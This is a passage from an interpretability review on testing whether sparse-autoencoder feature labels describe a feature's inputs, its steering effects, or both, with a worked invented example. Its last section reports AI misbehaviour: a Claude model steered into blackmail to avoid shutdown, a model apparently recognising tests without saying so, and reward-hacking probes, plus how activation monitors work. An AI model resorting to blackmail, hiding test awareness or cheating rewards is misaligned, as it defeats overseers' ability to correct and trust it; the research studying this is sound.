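Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores for features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They computed the fuzzing scores for labels written from activating texts and the intervention scores for different labels, written from the features' effects. The correlation therefore doesn't show that labels that better describe a feature's inputs are worse at predicting its effects, although Arad and colleagues cite it as showing roughly this.

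The correlation therefore means that features whose inputs are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe. For example, the feature that promotes words about reputation has a detection score of only 0.6, although its effect is plain. Paulo and colleagues point out that explaining such a feature from its inputs means approximating everything the model computes before the feature, whereas its effect may be a simple list of words.

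Arad and colleagues measured two roles that a feature can have. They took 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found the 20 tokens that rank highest in each feature's logit projection. Call this list $L$. For the input score, they found the token with the highest activation in each of 20 to 100 texts. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, the score is the share that also appears in the projection:

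$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the token from $L$ that ranked highest in the model's predictions. If $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

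The rank hardly matters for likely tokens, since a rank of 100 in a vocabulary of 250,000 lowers $P$ by only 0.04%. The output score is therefore close to the probability that steering gives to the best token on the list. The steering is very strong, at ten times the highest activation of any feature on the prompt, so the score supports claims about steering but not about normal use.

The "primary" feature in layer 8, which made the model repeat "school", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a well-chosen strength, this feature made the model write about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", but at a higher strength the model just repeated "hair".

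Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Even the features that scored high on both often promoted a word that follows their top token instead of the token itself. For example, amplifying a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

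The input score is high only if a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. Arad and colleagues computed it without using labels, so it does not measure how well a label fits. Suppose the "hair" feature is active on "long" and "blonde" in descriptions of people. The label "words that describe someone's hair" could predict its activations perfectly, but its input score would still be zero.

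The pattern across layers may also depend on the model. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, which helps its early features get a high input score. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, and Liu and Deng's results suggest that its early features would score close to zero, even though many respond to particular tokens just as clearly.

### What steering benchmarks measure

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods for making a model write about a given concept. For SAE features, the concept is the feature's existing label, so the benchmark tests whether labels written mostly from inputs predict the effects of steering. A judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

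SAE features did badly on AxBench, and Arad and colleagues suspected that the benchmark included many features that can't steer. They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of features and concepts on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then removed the features with an output score below 0.1. The table also includes Wu and colleagues' results for prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, and for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights.

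| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but that figure compares their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' scores. Their filtered features scored 86% higher than their unfiltered ones in layer 20 and 21% higher in layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts that go with the discarded features, so the filtered score covers an easier set of concepts than the scores for prompting and LoRA. The gain still means that many labels score poorly on AxBench because their features, regardless of the label, have little effect on the tokens in their own projections.

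Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations do little to predict which features steer well now looks too strong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features mainly by their inputs and got much better steering than Wu and colleagues had. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They counted a feature as flagging a post if it was active on enough of the post's tokens, then measured how well each feature's flags matched each tag.

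Jørgensen and Hansen used an F1 score, adjusted as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so it favours features that are active almost only on posts with the tag. This is a much stricter input test than telling activating texts from random ones. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA. They did better than simple baselines, such as steering along the average difference between texts with and without the concept, but worse than prompting. Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score and chose features by their inputs alone. The chosen features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so simpler labels don't fully explain the improvement.

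Simpler labels played some part, since prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for every feature, which they say Wu and colleagues did not do. They could not steer well with the features they tried in Llama 3.1 8B. Their result shows that a label that matches a feature's inputs very well can also match its effect on outputs, at least for common topics in one model. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary labels.

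The judge's strictness affects all of these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature labeled "ornithology" and asked for the history of Walt Disney. The model described Disney as a mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge scored the answer 0 on whether it included the concept, which made the overall score 0. A reader who took "ornithology" to cover anything about birds would have called the steering a success.

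### Comparing whole autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with better input scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged the detection accuracy of the labels of 1,000 features and measured steering on 100 of those features with AxBench's method. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of SAE pairs in which the one with the better labels also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse.

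The association between label quality and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42, which means the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. It was slightly negative at the two densest settings, but those values could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well. They amplified each feature and ranked the features by how much this changed the probability of the model's top token. For each SAE, they tried several groups of highly ranked features and kept the one that steered best. Average steering scores more than doubled in all three models, but the association with label quality fell to 0.08, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.22.

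Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best. But their interpretability score is still an average over the whole SAE, while the new steering score covers only a few selected features, whose labels may be much better or worse than average. Testing whether more interpretable features steer better within that group would require scoring those features' own labels. Wang and colleagues found only that an SAE's average label quality is a poor predictor of how well its best features can steer.

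Even the original value of 0.30 can't be applied to single labels. SAEs with better labels on average could steer better on average even if, within each SAE, the best-labeled features steered no better than the rest.

### Which results concern the same label

| Comparison | Same label on both sides? | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues' pass rates for one kind of label | Yes | The label fits inputs better than effects, or the output test missed the effect. |
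| AxBench scores for SAE features | Yes, but without a matching input score | The label is a poor guide to steering. |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 100 pairs | No, two labels for one feature | Inputs and effects suggest different descriptions. |
| Paulo and colleagues' correlation | No, two labels for each feature | Some features are easier to describe from one side. |
| Arad and colleagues' two scores | No labels | A feature promotes other tokens than those that activate it. |
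| Wang and colleagues' rankings | No, averages over many labels | Choosing an SAE by its labels may not give the best one for steering. |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the input and output tests separately, so their pass rates don't show how often a label fits a feature's inputs but not its effects. For the Llama features in the first table, 56.4% of labels from activating texts passed the input test and 49.6% passed the output test. The share that passed the input test but failed the output test could be anywhere from about 7%, if every label that passed the output test also passed the input test, to about 50%, if every label that failed the output test passed the input test. If the two results were unrelated, it would be about 28%. Reporting how many labels passed both tests would settle the figure, although some of the failures would still come from noise in the output test.

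## Judging a label when the evidence conflicts

When a label passes an input test but fails an output test, the researcher can discard it, rewrite it or blame one of the tests. She can't tell from the two scores which is right, so she needs a further test that would give a different result under each possible explanation of the conflict. She also has to consider what she claimed, because a failed steering test can't refute a label that she offers only as a guide to which texts activate the feature.

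Noise is the easiest explanation to rule out, so she should first repeat both tests with new texts and prompts. Small output tests provide little evidence. Suppose a judge uses the label to pick the steered text out of three and gets 12 of 30 right. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 25% to 58%. That range includes the 33% expected from guessing, but also higher rates, which would mean the label helps identify the text.

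### An input pattern but no effect

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both look like "green". The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both are active on the word "green" and in similar contexts, and both promote tokens related to green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

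They then looked at which later features each one influences. The feature that had no effect on the question about grass influences features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When they asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the same feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The question about grass could not have revealed this effect. The label "green" was too broad and needed to be narrowed to something like "green in colour codes".

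Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, only by bringing a magnet close. A null result likewise applies only to the prompts and edits that the researcher tried. Other explanations for it call for different tests:

| Possible explanation | Test | Verdict if the test confirms it |
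|---|---|---|
| The label is broader than the feature's role. | Use prompts that depend on the later features it influences. | Narrow the label. |
| The edit is too weak or in the wrong place. | Raise the strength in steps, and edit every token where the feature is active. | Keep the label, and state the strength it needs. |
| Other features carry the same information. | Ablate likely substitutes together, and compare with random groups of the same total size. | Keep the label, but claim use only for the group. |
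| The feature acts only on later features. | Measure whether those features change. | Keep the label, and add the later effect. |
| Nothing later in the model depends on the feature. | Run all the tests above and find no effect. | Keep it for detection, and reject it for steering or use. |

The last verdict needs a positive control, which is a feature known to have an effect. If the same set-up shows no effect for that feature either, the set-up is faulty.

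Choosing suitable prompts is the hard part. Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means that Claude always ranked that feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens from the logit projection hardly helped (0.446), but adding the later features that each candidate influences instead lowered the score to 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, the cases are deliberately hard, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Still, the results suggest that the later features a candidate influences may help in finding a prompt that would reveal a missing effect.

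### An effect but no input pattern

The features that promote female pronouns and words about reputation are of this kind. The explainer may have failed because it searched for something the texts have in common, while each feature is active wherever the model is about to predict a certain word.

To find out whether the feature has an input pattern, the researcher can ablate it, record the probability the model still assigns to "she" or "her" at each position, and compare the positions where the feature had been active with the rest. Without the ablation, the test would be circular, because the feature itself raises those probabilities. If the average is 12% where the feature was active and 0.5% elsewhere, the feature does have an input pattern, and a label can describe it. The feature is active where the rest of the model already makes a female pronoun more likely.

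If the two averages are about the same, the feature may respond to several unrelated things. The researcher can sort the activating texts into groups and apply Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test to each. If the feature responds to new texts from every group, its label should be a list of inputs instead of a single phrase. If it responds to almost none of the new texts, a better explainer is unlikely to find a pattern.

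The effect might also appear only when she steers the feature far above its normal activations. If ablating the feature on texts where it is active doesn't change the model's probabilities for words about reputation, she should keep the label only for describing what steering does.

Whichever explanation is right, a researcher can keep a label for the feature's effect on outputs. She should reject any label for its inputs that fails on new texts, however plausible it sounds.

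### Two clear patterns that differ

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that labels what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. They tested it on 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, spread evenly over five layers. An input label passed if at least 80% of the prompts that fit it activated the feature and at least 80% of the near misses did not. An output label passed if it accounted for at least half of the feature's promotion of tokens, after subtracting for suppressed tokens that it wrongly covered.

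Both labels passed for 215 features. The two labels expressed the same concept for only about 63 of them. For about 137, the concepts were different but clearly related. One of these features is active on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". For the other 15 or so, the two labels had no evident connection. One of these features is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

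So when both labels are good, they usually differ, and that alone is no reason to reject either. How often they differ depends on how similar two labels must be to count as the same. Liu and colleagues count a feature that is active on game mechanics and promotes "balance" and "nerf" as having two different concepts, although one could call both "game balance". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar labels in 41% of their pairs, compared with 29% here.

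A language model acting as judge can also invent a connection between almost any two concepts. One control is to give it mismatched pairs, such as the inputs of the tourism feature and the outputs of a masonry feature. If it finds a clear connection in half of those, its verdicts on the correctly matched pairs are weak evidence of a real connection.

A more serious possibility is that the feature has different effects in different kinds of text. Suppose a feature is active on both business news and military history, but promotes "war" only in military history. Someone who pooled all the texts might wrongly write "promotes 'war' in business news". Measuring the effect separately for each group of activating texts would reveal the difference, and the researcher should then split the label.

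Even a correct two-part label can be ambiguous. The label "active on business competition; promotes 'war'" fits two different cases. Suppose that amplifying the feature multiplies the odds of "war" by four in both business news and a cookery column. The business context then determines only when the feature is active without steering, and steering with it will make "war" more likely in any text. Now suppose that amplifying the feature has the same effect in business news but doesn't change the odds in the cookery column. The effect then depends on the context, so steering will fail outside business text, and the label should add "only there".

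### An effect opposite to the label

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that turning up their "AI self-disclaimer" feature made disclaimers rarer. Sometimes a label conflicts with a feature's effects because the input test was too weak to catch a bad label. For example, texts about honesty and deception share much of their vocabulary, so a scorer that only has to distinguish them from random texts could accept either label. A "deception" label is too narrow if the feature is just as active on honest testimony as on false testimony, and wrong if the feature is active only on honest testimony.

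The output measure can mislead too. Because probabilities add up to one, a feature that strongly promotes "deceit" and "fraud" can make "deception" less probable. A tester who counts only that word will record a reversal. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring an output label on everything the feature promotes and suppresses:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{promotion the label covers} - \text{suppression it wrongly covers}}{\text{total promotion}}.$$

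Suppose a feature raises the logit of "cute" by 3 and of "lovely" by 2, and lowers the logit of "fierce" by 2. The label "affectionate words" scores 5/5 = 1. "Words for describing animals" covers all three tokens and scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. "Fierce words" scores −2/5 = −0.4, while an irrelevant label such as "days of the week" scores 0. A pass-or-fail test would treat the last two labels alike, although "fierce words" describes what the feature suppresses.

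If the reversal survives these checks, the researcher should raise the feature in small steps, up to its normal maximum and then beyond. A feature that promotes disclaimers at normal strengths and suppresses them only at extreme ones can keep its label, but the label should state the range. If even a small increase makes disclaimers rarer, and ablation makes them more common, the feature is a suppressor. It might be active once the model has written a disclaimer and make a second one less likely. In that case, the label should be "active on disclaimers; suppresses further ones", because "disclaimers" alone would be a bad label for steering.

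### Four published standards

These verdicts rest on rules about what counts as enough evidence, and researchers have proposed several. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each claim separately:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a feature | The label fits selected activating texts. | It predicts activation on unseen texts of both kinds. | It survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones. |
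| Prediction or diagnosis | The feature correlates with the target in the training data. | It predicts well on new data, against a relevant baseline. | It generalises, is well calibrated, and does not owe its success to confounding or leaked data. |
| Role in a mechanism | The feature is active alongside the behaviour. | A targeted edit has the predicted effect. | Controls cover reconstruction error, altered meanings and alternative routes. |
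| Control of a task | A few chosen examples work. | Performance beats a baseline, and the researcher checks other abilities. | Baselines are matched, and the effect is robust and lasts. |

The advantage of this scheme is that it grades claims about a feature rather than the feature itself. For example, there can be strong evidence that the feature linking business with "war" detects business news, but weak evidence that it can steer output towards business news. The Mechanistic Validity project's weakest-part rule makes sense within one row of the table, but not across rows.

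The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so two people could grade the same result differently. Its row for descriptions also covers only activations, so a researcher whose label describes an effect has to use the standards from the rows on mechanisms and control.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, offer numbers instead. If $P$ is the model's normal performance on a task, then

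$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{without the feature}}}{P}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{P_{\text{with only the feature}}}{P},$$

where "with only the feature" means that the researcher replaces the activations of everything else with reference values. Specificity is the size of the feature's effect on the target task divided by the sum of its effects on that task and on a set of control tasks. Suppose that a model gets 90% of next-year questions right, and that ablating a "years" feature reduces this to 60%. Necessity is 1 − 60/90 = 0.33. If the ablation also costs 3 points on each of five other tasks, specificity is 30/(30 + 15) = 0.67.

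This makes results comparable, and Barez and colleagues require the same measurements on random components of matched size. But the scores need careful interpretation. With twenty control tasks instead of five, the specificity of the same feature falls to 0.33. On a task with two possible answers, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% brings the model down to chance, yet necessity is only 0.44. A single feature will nearly always have a sufficiency close to zero, because removing everything else eliminates almost all behaviour. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that the full set of tests may be impractical for large studies.

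None of the three numbers tests the label's wording, which affects only the choice of tasks. Another of their measures does test it, by taking the difference between people's success rates at predicting the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. A label that doesn't improve anyone's predictions fails as an explanation, even if the feature has a large effect.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors who interpret a result to say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions it needs in a numbered section. They also want authors to test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what would count against it. For example, someone who steers with a feature and concludes that the model uses it assumes that steering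 works through the model's normal route, and readers can challenge that assumption only if they know about it. Lin and Liu's best argument is that a successful edit is equally compatible with a normal and an abnormal route, so a larger effect does not justify the assumption.

Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and authors could copy the same list into every paper. Lin and Liu anticipate this and want reviewers to tell real tests from boilerplate. Their evidence that unstated assumptions are widespread is also weak. None of the ten papers they examined more closely had a section disclosing its assumptions. They report the same for a further 30 papers, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of these, which would seldom reveal such a section. The two coders agreed only weakly on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance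 and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu point out that the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts.

The fourth standard is usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems and measuring the results. A companion post argues that interpretability can be valuable without near-complete understanding. The team considers interpretability good at qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", and wants researchers to judge their work by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

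Usefulness on a task is an appealing test because the result is clear. If a monitor catches 95% of known cases with few false alarms, people can use it without settling whether its feature "really" represents deception. But Joshi and colleagues point out that we can't infer from success on a proxy when that success will carry over to new conditions. The monitor would catch the same 95% if someone renamed its feature "feature 4112", so its success does not validate the label. Usefulness tests a label only when people rely on its words, for example to choose the feature from thousands of others.

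### A combined procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of these standards and the tests described so far. Nobody has evaluated it as a whole.

1. **State the claim and the use.** Write down what the feature should do, where the label will be used, and which results would count as failure.
2. **Check reliability.** Repeat each test with new texts, prompts and, if possible, another scorer. The scorer needs checking too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) does this with 80 artificial features whose correct explanations are known. Each correct label has a rival that reverses which of two kinds of text activates the feature more strongly. Because both labels name the same texts as active, a yes-or-no test can't separate them.
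3. **Test on unseen texts and hard negatives.** Include texts that fit the label, near misses that don't, and a large random sample.
4. **Intervene at several strengths.** Start within the feature's normal range and compare with random features or directions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses KL divergence to set the strength. Ablate the feature where it is normally active.
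5. **Measure off-target effects.** Choose abilities and behaviours that the edit should leave alone.
6. **Write a two-part label if the inputs and effects differ.** Test any revised label on fresh data.

The order matters because each step can make the later ones unnecessary. A researcher who only wants to find texts can stop after step 3. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A feature could pass every step because the tester chose easy near misses.

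### An invented feature

Suppose an automatic pipeline has labelled a feature "overdue payments". A company wants to use the feature to find emails about late payments, and perhaps to make a model write such emails. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first sets her thresholds. For detection, the feature should be active on at least 80% of the texts that fit the label and on at most 20% of the near misses. For steering, amplifying the feature should raise the share of texts about overdue payments by at least 10 percentage points more than amplifying random directions does. She then scores the label on five different samples of texts and gets scores between 0.86 and 0.90, which is stable enough to continue.

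In the next test, the feature is active on 172 of 200 new texts about overdue payments (86%) and on 1 of 200 random texts. It is also active on 9 of 100 texts about payments made on time, which is acceptably few, and on 61 of 100 texts about late homework, overdue library books and missed deadlines. The label is too narrow, so she changes it to "something late or overdue" and collects new texts. The feature is active on 168 of 200 texts that fit the new label (84%) and on 14 of 200 near misses (7%), which include texts about deadlines met and apologies for things other than lateness.

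She then amplifies the feature on 200 neutral prompts at each strength, where 1 is its typical activation.

| Strength | Mentions something overdue | Apologises | Apologises, random directions | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 3% | 41% | 6% | 38% |

The steering claim fails because the feature barely makes the model write about anything overdue. But it clearly makes the model apologise. It does so even at half the typical activation, so the effect does not depend on extreme steering. At a strength of 5, over a third of the texts are incoherent, and someone who had tested only that setting could have attributed the apologies to damage from the steering.

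Ablation tests whether the model relies on the feature when nobody steers it. On 200 prompts about late payments and deliveries, the model apologises 46% of the time. Ablating the feature reduces this to 31%, while ablating random features that are about equally active on the same prompts reduces it only to 45%. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the feature's necessity is 1 − 31/46 = 0.33. The feature contributes to the apologies, but the model can also produce them without it.

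She checks for side effects at a strength of 2. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions falls from 81% to 79%, compared with 80% for random directions. But refusals of harmless requests rise from 1% to 6%, perhaps because many refusals begin with "I'm sorry". At a strength of 1 they rise only to 2%, so she recommends a maximum strength of 1.

Her final label is "active on text about something late or overdue; promotes apologies". The original label covered too few of the inputs that activate the feature and was wrong about its effect on outputs. A score based on only inputs or only effects would have revealed just one of these errors. To use the two-part label as an explanation of the model's behaviour, she should state the remaining assumption that ablation doesn't push the model into an abnormal state. She should also test the label on other kinds of prompt, because all the ablation prompts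 concerned payments and deliveries.

### What can be done for millions of features

Nobody can run this whole procedure on every feature in a large autoencoder. The input side is the cheapest part. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labels cost about $200 per million features and detection scores about $6,000. Harder negatives add little to this cost if they come from texts that activate features with similar decoder directions, since the pipeline has already collected those texts. Logit projections and the connections between features come from the weights, with some extra statistics on which features are active together.

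Interventions are more expensive, particularly if an agent designs them. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token-change method used about 4,800 tokens of language-model text per feature, while Liu and colleagues' own agent used about 758,000. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, labeling a million features would cost about $4,800 with the token-change method and $758,000 with the agent. The agent's output labels scored higher, averaging 67% compared with 28% for the token-change method, and its token count also includes producing the input label and the connection between the two labels. Reusing lessons from earlier features can reduce the cost. When Liu and colleagues transferred such lessons to another model, the agent needed 14.5% fewer tokens.

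The sensible compromise is to run the quick tests on every feature, and the full procedure only on a random sample and on any feature that somebody is about to rely on. A random sample of 400 labels is enough to estimate the share of bad labels in the whole collection to within about five percentage points, though it doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are bad. Steps 1 and 6 also need some human judgement, because a pipeline can't determine what a reader will use the label for.

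### Monitoring and steering

The same label can be valid for monitoring but invalid for steering, or the reverse. For monitoring, the feature mainly has to be active in the right cases, while for steering, its effect and side effects matter most.

The invented feature could serve as a monitor, but it would need more testing. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 concern something overdue, 4,000 are near misses and 95,000 are unrelated. At the measured rates, the feature would flag 840, 280 and 475 of these, so 53% of the flagged emails would be correct. But the rate for unrelated emails comes from one active text in 200, and the true rate could be as high as 2.8%, in which case fewer than a quarter of the flagged emails would be correct. A larger random sample would therefore be more useful for testing this monitor than any steering experiment.

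Some results on real models show the same division. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword or similarity search. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. So where a developer has plenty of labelled cases, a trained classifier is usually the better monitor. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes trained classifiers, called probes, that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. These probes are valid to the extent that they detect real cheating, and nobody needs to label a feature to use them. Google DeepMind suggests using such probes as a low-compute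 first layer of monitoring, with more compute-intensive methods to investigate what they flag.

Labels matter more when there are few known cases. Goel and colleagues compared several features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Two of the features activated on similar texts and promoted similar tokens, but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. Based on the later features that each one influences, the researchers interpret one as concerning acting on desperation and the other as concerning only describing it.

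An auditor who picked a "desperation" feature by its label could easily have chosen the wrong one for steering. The experiment is less informative about monitoring. It shows that the feature can lead to blackmail, but not that it would be active if a model turned to blackmail without being steered, or that it would stay inactive when a user writes about being desperate. A monitor's designer would have to measure both.

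The same questions apply to natural language autoencoders, which describe whole activation vectors instead of single features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The autoencoder's descriptions pointed to cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward these descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts.

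Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic wants tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only what a model writes may miss more. These tools now feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. When they only supplement other monitors, a mistaken description mostly wastes a reviewer's time, provided the other monitors cover the cases it misses. If the description alone decided whether to stop a model, the developer would need to know how often it misses real misbehaviour, which a few convincing examples could not establish.
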